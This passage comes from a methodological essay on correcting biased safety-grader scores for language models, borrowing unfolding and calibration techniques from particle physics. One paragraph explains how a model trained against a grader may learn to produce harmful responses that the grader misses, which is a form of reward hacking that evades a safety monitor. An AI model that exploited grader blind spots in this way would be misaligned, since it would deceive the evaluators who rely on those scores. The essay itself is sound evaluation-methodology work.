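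|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from 50 responses, so the smaller differences could be chance, but HarmBench's misses rose from 6 to 18. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four graders.

Suppose an evaluator calibrates the HarmBench grader on the original responses and then tests a model that writes in a storytelling style. If 50% of the model's responses are harmful, the grader flags 39% and the correction gives 26%. If 10% are harmful, the grader flags 19% and the correction gives −4.5%. In both cases the raw score is closer to the truth.

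Tone also affects grading. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer. The responses were identical except that one opened with an apology, so a good grader would call this a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, while Command R usually preferred the other and Command R Plus was nearly indifferent. In a more realistic test, the team compared responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. This shifted win rates by up to 15 percentage points. Rewording responses to make them longer without changing their meaning shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points.

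Agreement with human labels did not reliably predict which graders resisted these effects. The paper explains that a grader that merely detects apologies can still pass validation, because it will agree well with people if most of the safe responses in the labelled set contain an apology. Its errors appear only when a model apologizes and then complies, or refuses without apologizing.

These graders date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do better. Walsh and Ivan tested a scoring system built on GPT-5 models in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026). The system marks students' answers about workplace situations from 1 to 5. Adding a restatement of the scenario made the answers 77% longer but left the average score unchanged. Duplicating the answer lowered the average from 3.11 to 2.82. Spelling errors had little effect until they reached about a third of all characters.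 But the system's designers built it to ignore writing quality and trained it on more than 26,000 human-rated answers, far more than most safety evaluators have.

Averaging several graders won't necessarily remove a hidden variable's effect, because the graders may share a weakness. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating quality from shared influences such as length by analysing how the graders' scores vary together. The method needs no labels and cut errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. But by default it treats the strongest shared pattern in continuous scores as quality. If apologies strongly affect every grader's scores, that pattern could be tone, and the evaluator would need some human labels to find out.

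The definition of harm can also be a hidden variable. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that 13 graders could learn from new information but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the safety definition departed from their existing leanings. If an evaluator tightens the rubric for a medical chatbot, the human labels will change but many of the grades will not. The old response matrix will then be wrong, even though the grader and the model are the same as before.

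### Uncertain settings

Physicists often know the form of a detector's errors but not their exact size. In the main example of *Machine Learning-based Unfolding for Cross Section Measurements*, the unknown is a single number that scales how much the detector blurs jet momentum. A wrong value biases the unfolded spectrum. Physicists usually repeat the unfolding with several plausible values and treat the variation in the results as an uncertainty. This takes a lot of computation and often overstates the uncertainty.

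An evaluator can do this easily. For the yes-or-no grader, lowering the assumed specificity from 80% to 75% would change the corrected rate from 10% to 3%, and raising it to 85% would change the rate to 16%. If the evaluator can't rule out drift of that size, the uncertainty range is at least 3% to 16%, however many transcripts there are.

The paper's own method, Profile OmniFold, estimates the uncertain setting and the true spectrum together. This works only if their effects on the data can be distinguished. In the paper's simplest example, every true value produces two measurements, and the uncertain setting affects only one of them. A yes-or-no grader provides no such second measurement, so a rise in the flagged share from 27% to 36% is equally consistent with more harm and with more false alarms. A second grader with well-measured errors might help if its own errors had not changed.

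Even with suitable data, the method can reach different answers from different starting values. The team picks the answer whose predicted measurements best match the real ones, but warns that this does not show the estimated true distribution is right.

### The 2026 audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest study of these problems for safety graders. The team took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and used five methods of eliciting harm to collect responses from four open models. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. It then compared these labels with the verdicts of four graders, all published in 2024.

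To measure accuracy across models and methods, the team drew a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On unmodified requests, HarmBench's grader was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to grade overall. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have fixed this. For Llama's responses, the probability that the JailJudge grader scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the method.

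Accuracy also varied by individual request and by harm category, though the audit shows the category results only in a plot. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to grade raised the average accuracy to 70%. The team picked those requests using the same labels it used to measure accuracy, so part of that gain may be luck.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. Its introduction gives 6,442 labels, but the 2,370 from the team and 4,272 from hired labellers add up to 6,642, the total in the abstract. The paper describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total, but they are 22%. The two percentages appear to be swapped, since the paper also reports that ratings become rarer from 1 to 5. The average accuracy before selecting requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

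How the team chose responses to label matters more. To save effort, people labelled only responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The labels therefore don't cover harm that StrongREJECT missed. They also leave out the plain refusals that almost any grader would pass, so the sample is unusually hard to grade.

Suppose two graders each have a specificity of 80% and see the same 900 harmless responses. The first flags 180 of them. If the second also flags 90 of those 180, its specificity appears to be 50% when measured only on responses the first flagged. The audit's accuracies therefore measure how graders perform on difficult cases, and an evaluator can't use them as the sensitivity and specificity in a correction for all responses.

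The labels can be used to measure the grader's precision (called purity earlier). The team multiplied each method's reported success rate by the grader's precision for that method. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this adjustment, which is good evidence that false alarms can reverse a ranking.

Multiplying the flagged share by the precision underestimates total harm, though, because on average the product equals the true rate times the sensitivity. For the yes-or-no grader, this gives 9% when the true rate is 10%, and 45% when it is 50%. The shortfall depends on the miss rate, which the audit could not measure. Precision also changes with the true rate, so each model and method needs its own precision estimate.

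### Outputs chosen with a grader's help

Some of the audit's false alarms come from selection. If a process keeps or rejects responses based on a grader's verdict, the grader's error rates on the remaining responses differ from those on the calibration set.

The rule for counting failures can inflate the failure rate by itself. Suppose an evaluator draws 10 responses to each prompt and records a failure if the grader flags any of them. If the grader has a specificity of 80% and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model is recorded as failing on about 89% of prompts.

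Selection can also hide harm. Suppose a developer uses the yes-or-no grader to block flagged responses, and an evaluator then grades the remaining responses with the same grader. Of 1,000 responses, 730 remain, and 10 of those are harmful. If the grader gives the same verdicts again, it flags none of them, so its sensitivity on these responses is zero. The standard correction then estimates a harmful rate of −29%, while the true rate is 1.4%.

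Training a model to score well with a grader can have a similar but less visible effect, because the model may learn to produce the harmful responses that the grader misses. A calibration set collected before training would not reveal the change. Evaluating with a different grader helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the grader used in training. In the audit, graders were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

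### Which estimators survive which change

Different corrections require different quantities to stay the same between the calibration set and the test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee and colleagues, describes these requirements for several estimators. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs a stable P(grade | truth). A method that converts grades into probabilities of harm needs a stable P(truth | grade). PPI needs a stable average gap between labels and grades.

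The shift experiment in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, described earlier, favoured Rogan-Gladen, but it changed only the true rate, not the grader's error rates. Such a shift can make the methods' estimates differ widely. For example, if the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the true rate is 50% in the test set and 25% in the calibration set, the formulas give average estimates of 50% for Rogan-Gladen, 40% for PPI and 32% for the method based on P(truth | grade).

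The next table shows both cases for the yes-or-no grader, calibrated on a model with a true rate of 10%. In the first case, the new model has a true rate of 50% and the grader is unchanged. In the second, the true rate stays at 10% and the grader's specificity falls from 80% to 70%.

| Estimate | True rate rises to 50% | Specificity falls, true rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 55% | 36% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | 23% |
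| PPI with the old labels | 38% | 19% |
| P(truth given grade) | 19% | 13% |

The ranking of the three corrections reverses. The method based on P(truth | grade) does best in the second column largely because it pulls every estimate towards the calibration model's rate, which happens to be correct in that column. An evaluator can't choose between the methods without knowing which kind of change has occurred, and a new model may well involve both kinds.

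Labeling a random sample of outputs from the model under test removes the dilemma. These labels reflect the current true rate and the current errors, so all three corrections are again right on average in large samples. But the evaluator then can't reuse the same labels for many models, which is the main way a calibration set saves work.

### Calibration by stratum

A less demanding remedy is to divide responses into groups, or *strata*, in which the grader's errors are more stable. The evaluator measures a response matrix for each stratum, uses it to correct that stratum's scores, and averages the results, weighting each stratum by its number of test responses. Lee and colleagues propose this as future work, with short and long responses as an example, but do not test it.

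*Two Photon Physics at LEP2*, a study for an earlier collider at CERN, proposes a close equivalent in physics, which is to unfold the quantity of interest together with a second variable that affects how well the detector measures it, and then sum over the second variable. The resulting matrix no longer depends on how a simulation combines the two. The study warns that every cell needs enough simulated events, which limits the number of variables.

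Suppose half of a model's responses are stories and half are in the original style, and a tenth of each are harmful. With the HarmBench error rates, the grader would flag 23.8% of all responses. A correction calibrated only on the original style would give 2.7%, while correcting each style with its own error rates would give the correct 10%.

Stratifying need not add much noise. If 200 labels are split between the two styles, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses in each, and the number of graded transcripts is unlimited, the standard error is about 6 points, almost the same as when the labels are pooled. But small strata give unreliable estimates. If a random sample of 200 contains 20 harmful responses and the evaluator uses four strata, each has about five harmful responses. A grader with 90% sensitivity has a 59% chance of catching all five, which would make its measured sensitivity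 100%. With a five-level grader, four strata would also require estimating 80 probabilities.

Stratifying therefore works best with a few strata based on features that plausibly change the grader's errors, such as language, harm category, or whether a response opens with an apology. The evaluator must also be able to observe these features on every test response without a human label. True severity can't be observed this way, so reducing wide-bin bias requires a finer scale instead. If the grader reacts to an unrecorded feature, stratifying by other features will remove the bias only to the extent that they are related to it.

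## Testing a correction and comparing models without one

Physicists test an unfolding method on simulated data before they trust it on real data, and evaluators can run the same tests on a corrected score. Evaluators may be able to answer some questions without a correction, such as whether a model exceeds a limit or which of two models is safer.

### Closure and stress tests

In a *closure test*, the analyst simulates scores from a known true distribution, corrects them, and checks whether the correction recovers that distribution. The simplest version corrects the exact expected counts from the simulation behind the response matrix. Schmitt calls this version "not very meaningful" because nearly all common methods then give the right answer automatically. A better version uses independent samples. *Measurement of differential cross-sections in tt̄ and tt̄+jets production* (2024), an ATLAS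 study of top quarks, split its simulated events in two and unfolded one half using the other.

An evaluator can likewise split the calibration set, estimate the matrix from one half, correct the grades of the other half, and compare the result with that half's labels. This catches programming errors and shows how much noise the matrix adds. It can't show that the matrix is wrong for the model under test, because both halves come from the same conditions. If the yes-or-no grader's specificity has fallen to 70% but both the simulation and the correction use 80%, the correction recovers a simulated rate of 10% but gives 23% on the real scores.

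Labelling a random sample of outputs from the model under test can reveal that error. With 100 labels, the share labelled harmful has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The 13-point gap between that share and the corrected score is then about four standard errors if the original calibration was precise, and about two if the calibration used 100 labels per class.

A *stress test* repeats the simulation with a true distribution different from the one used to build the correction. In *Measurements of top-quark pair differential and double-differential cross-sections in the ℓ+jets channel* (2019), the ATLAS team changed the simulated spectra in several ways, including one that imitated a new particle. The unfolding preserved the changed shapes within the statistical uncertainties.

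The obvious counterpart for an evaluator is to double the share of severe harm. The table shows two ways of doing this for the five-level example. The penalty is the ordinary slope penalty with δ = 0.05, and the iteration starts from model A's true shares. All figures are average level 5 estimates in per cent.

| Simulated truth | True level 5 share | Inversion | Slope penalty | Four iterations |
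|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Model A, with 2 points moved from level 1 to level 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Model B | 4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The iteration gets model A exactly right only because it starts from the right answer. An evaluator who then tested only the simple doubling would conclude that both regularized methods can detect a rise in severe harm. Model B shows that they can miss such a rise when level 4 responses disappear at the same time.

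The kind of change used in a stress test therefore matters as much as its size. *Presenting Unbinned Differential Cross Section Results* (2021) gives the example of reweighting simulated events by a factor that changes linearly across the spectrum. Regularization preserves gradual changes like this one best, so a method can pass this test and still miss a sharp change.

*Leaving No Matter Unturned* (2024) describes another option, reweighting the simulation until it matches the real measurements. This makes the test more realistic, but models A and B produce almost the same grades, so an evaluator can't tell from matching the grades which of the two to simulate.

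Physicists often convert the error in a stress test into an uncertainty. For one set of distributions in *Measurements of observables sensitive to colour reconnection in tt̄ events* (2022), this uncertainty ranged from 0.1% to 2.2%. Such an uncertainty covers only changes like those tested. For example, the iteration's error is 0.5 points in the simple doubling, and an uncertainty of that size would not cover its 1.8-point error on model B.

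### Refolding the answer

*Refolding* passes the corrected distribution back through the response matrix and compares the result with the observed data, as in the goodness-of-fit test described earlier. An evaluator can do this with the real data because it doesn't require knowing the true distribution. A poor match points to a mistake in the calculation or too much regularization.

A good match between the refolded and raw scores is only weak evidence that a correction is right, because exact inversion always reproduces the raw scores, even with the wrong matrix. In the example of the outdated specificity, the corrected rate of 23% refolds to exactly the 36% that the grader flagged. A regularized answer can also refold well and be wrong, as happened with Schmitt's more strongly penalized result.

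The test is more useful when there are more grades than true categories. Schmitt's fits used 33 measured bins for 17 true ones, so the data could be inconsistent with the matrix. Suppose the yes-or-no grader also had a "borderline" grade, which it gave to 10% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones, and that its flags combined the harmful and borderline grades. The borderline share would then be 10% whatever the true rate.

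If the specificity fell because the grader called more harmless responses borderline, the borderline share would rise to 19%, and refolding would reveal the error. If the grader called them harmful instead, the borderline share would stay at 10%. The refolded scores would then match the observed scores exactly, even though the estimate would still be 23% instead of 10%.

### The bottom-line test

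A correction can't add information to the grades, so a comparison based on corrected scores should not be more decisive than the same comparison based on raw ones. Cousins, May and Sun (2016) propose a check for this, the *bottom-line test*, in *Should unfolded histograms be used to test hypotheses?* The analyst determines which of two theories the data favour, and by how much, before and after unfolding, and the two results should be materially the same.

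They tried it on a simulated spectrum. One theory predicted an exponential fall, and the other added a small excess at high values. Each simulated experiment had about 1,000 events in 10 bins, with blurring half a bin wide. They compared the theories on the raw counts with a likelihood ratio, and on the unfolded counts with a chi-square statistic that used the full covariance matrix. They unfolded the counts by inversion and by four D'Agostini iterations.

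Unfolding changed the results somewhat, but the loss of power was not dramatic. Most of that loss already appeared with inversion, which in principle loses no information. The software calculated each bin's variance from the observed count instead of the count the theory predicted, which weakens the test. The iteration started from the true distribution, so the experiment could not show how much a bad starting guess would worsen the results.

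Cousins and colleagues draw no general conclusion from such a simple case. They advise "extreme caution" when comparing unfolded data with theories and want analysts to run the bottom-line test more often. *Unfolding by Folding* (2020) applied the test to a new resampling method and to D'Agostini iteration. Both methods generally seemed to pass, though the paper says the question probably needs more study.

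The five-level example can fail the test in two ways. First, with 1,000 transcripts, the best test on the raw grades separates models A and B by only about 1.05 standard errors. Inversion gives the same figure if the analyst uses the full covariance matrix, but an analyst who has only the five error bars and treats them as independent would get about 1.8. Second, as the coverage figures showed, an evaluator who regularized with the slope penalty at δ = 0.005 would reject model B's correct value of 4% about half the time, although that value fits the raw grades.

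### The case for forward folding

*Forward folding* leaves the scores uncorrected. The analyst passes a hypothesis through the response matrix and compares the prediction with the raw scores.

The grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flagged 14% of 2,000 transcripts. The evaluator can test whether the true rate could be as low as 1% by calculating the share the grader would flag at that rate: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99% = 10.8%. The observed share is 3.2 points higher. If the grader's error rates are known exactly, that gap is 4.6 standard errors, and the evaluator can reject a true rate of 1%. If the error rates are estimated from 100 calibration labels per class, the predicted share is uncertain by 3.0 points, and the gap is only about one standard error.

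The corrected score gives the same answer, since 5% is also about one standard error above 1%. But forward folding also shows which labels would help. At a true rate of 1%, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the sensitivity hardly matters and the evaluator needs very few harmful examples, which are hard to find. With about 420 labelled harmless responses, the gap would be two standard errors, and with about 1,350 it would be three. Hand labelling alone again needs fewer labels. If the true rate were 5%, a random sample of 200 responses would contain about 10 harmful ones. If it were 1%, a sample would contain that many less than once in 20,000 tries.

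Forward folding has larger advantages when there are many categories. *How to Use Experimental Data to Compute the Probability of Your Theory* (2011) points out that a theoretical prediction has no random fluctuations, so folding it doesn't amplify noise or require regularization. The matrix doesn't need an inverse either, so *A response-matrix-centred approach to presenting cross-section measurements* divides the true events much more finely than the measured ones. An evaluator could do the same with a yes-or-no grader by giving mild harm, severe harm and different writing styles their own columns in the matrix. Every column would need its own calibration labels, but the hypothesis could then include the mix of cases within "harmful".

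The same paper handles uncertainty in the matrix by publishing a set of plausible matrices. The reader calculates the likelihood of the raw counts under each one and averages the results. An evaluator could produce such a set by resampling the calibration labels.

Physicists who defend unfolding reply that other people need unfolded results, above all to compare different experiments. Lyons (2019), in *PHYSTATν at CERN (January 2019)*, agrees that folding a theory is easier than unfolding data, but says unfolding also seems necessary for tuning a simulation, because folding the simulation again at every step may take too much computing. *EFT Workshop at Notre Dame* (2024) reports that theorists find unfolded results very useful because they can work with them without knowing detector details.

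Kuusela's earlier point that future theorists could fold their own predictions assumes they have the response matrix. Volobouev objected in 2015 that physicists knew their response functions imperfectly and had no standards for publishing them. Brenner and colleagues offer a middle course, because an unregularized result with its full covariance matrix still allows a meaningful test.

The practical objection hardly applies to a grader, because its response matrix has only four entries for a two-level scale, or 25 for a five-level one. Evaluators can therefore use forward folding whenever they have a definite hypothesis. Release decisions often involve a vaguer one, such as "no more than 1.5% of responses are at level 5", which many distributions satisfy, but the strict bounds described earlier can handle it. Readers who want to know how harmful a model is will still need a corrected estimate.

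### Ranking models on raw scores

If the same yes-or-no grader scores two models and makes errors at the same rates on both, then on average

difference in flagged shares = J × difference in true rates

where J is Youden's index. As long as J is positive, the raw scores put the models in the right order but understate the gap. With the 90%/80% grader, true rates of 10% and 20% become flagged shares of 27% and 34%. With 1,000 transcripts per model, this gap of 7 points is 3.4 standard errors, and the evaluator needs no labels to calculate that.

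Correcting both scores restores the gap to 10 points but doesn't make the ranking more certain, and it can make the ranking look less certain than it is. With 100 calibration labels per class, the corrected rates have standard errors of about 5.5 and 5.1 points. The difference between them has a standard error of only 3.0 points, because both rates contain the same calibration error and most of it cancels. Treating the two errors as independent would give 7.5 points instead, and the models would seem hard to tell apart.

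Because J sets the size of the raw gap, it is a good measure for choosing a grader to rank models. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) tested this in 100,000 simulated scenarios with three graders and five models. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it ranks graders exactly as J does. Choosing the grader by plain accuracy or by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, produced roughly 30–50% more ranking errors than choosing it by balanced accuracy.

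### When errors differ between models

Suppose the grader's specificity is 80% on the model with a true rate of 20%, but only 70% on the model with a true rate of 10%, perhaps because of its writing style. The grader then flags 34% of the first model's responses and 36% of the second's, so the safer model looks worse. Correcting both scores with a specificity of 80% gives 20% and 23%, which is still the wrong order. A correction that uses the same error rates for every model can't fix a ranking, because it applies the same increasing linear function to every score.

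Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the general condition for the order to reverse, which is that the difference between the two models' biases outweighs the true gap. They study AI agents, whose records can be short or very long, and cite an analysis of web agents in which three graders recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of the records but only 18–48% in the longest third.

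Ameur and colleagues used a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents and corrected every score with the same pair of error rates, which were known exactly. The largest bias was 24.5 percentage points, and the correction never recovered the full ranking of the agents in 250 runs. They then added human labels on randomly chosen episodes. Their estimator, which is related to prediction-powered inference, weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. It kept the largest bias below 0.3 percentage points.

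A grader's errors can also depend on its relationship to the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language-model graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The paper recommends calibrating each grader separately for each model.

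Comparisons between prompts have the same weakness. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied how often six models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916 overall, which looks good, but its observed false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. (With 48 responses per prompt type, chance could explain much of that range.)

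A larger audit scored 300 matched cases under each prompt it compared. By the automatic scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. By the labels of a second language model, used as the reference, the rise was only 2.3 points, and its interval included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both scorers. Crayton also corrected one of these with separate error rates for each prompt, but the 95% interval ran from −15 to +20 points, too wide to be useful.

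Errors that all go in one direction can be just as misleading. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared rules for estimating how likely an answer is to be right. Their simplest grader, which required an exact match with a reference answer, accepted no wrong answers but rejected 42% of the correct ones. This favoured rules that expressed low confidence. The chosen rules beat the model's own stated confidence by 0.239 on the Brier score, a measure of squared error, when scored with that grader's labels, but were worse by 0.103 when scored with human labels. On new questions they were worse by only 0.017, and the interval included zero.

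Feng and colleagues show that a grading error affects the comparison only when the two rules assign different confidence to the misgraded answer. Errors on identical responses likewise cancel when an evaluator compares two versions of a model, so the evaluator should concentrate on transcripts where the versions behave differently.

Checking that error rates are equal can take more work than comparing the models by hand. Crayton calculates that it takes 292 harmless responses per prompt to detect a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates when the rates are around 20–30%. A difference of that size reversed the ranking above. But labelling about 200 random responses from each model, without using the grader, would give an 80% chance of detecting the true difference between 10% and 20%.

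With three or more levels, equal errors don't guarantee the right order either, as in the earlier example of models C and D. An evaluator who reports a raw ranking on such a scale should check whether it stays the same under other plausible response matrices.

### What to publish

Physicists have argued for years that papers should include more than the unfolded result. One proposal in *PhyStat-ν 2016 at the IPMU* (2018) was to publish the uncorrected data with the matrix and the detection efficiencies, so that others can fold their own theories. Lyons recommends publishing the original data, the unfolded version with its covariance matrix, and the response matrix. For a safety evaluation, the equivalent list would be:

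- **Raw counts.** Give the number of responses at each grade for each model, with the version and settings of the grader. Later readers can then apply a better matrix.
- **The response matrix, as counts.** "90 of 100" tells readers how uncertain the 90% is. Where the labels allow it, give separate counts for each model and each type of response.
- **The calibration data.** List the label, grade, prompt identifier and source model for each response, along with how the evaluator selected it. If the text is dangerous, these columns are still useful without it, and they don't expose the grader's own prompt to developers who might train against it.
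- **The strength rule.** State the penalty or starting guess, the rule for choosing the strength, the value it gave, and whether the evaluator fixed the rule before seeing the scores. Include the stress tests, especially any that the method failed.
- **The corrected shares with their full covariance matrix.** This should cover the errors that different models share through the calibration set. In the five-level example, a reader who adds the inverted shares at levels 4 and 5 would calculate a standard error of 5.7 points from the separate error bars. With the covariance, it is 3.5.
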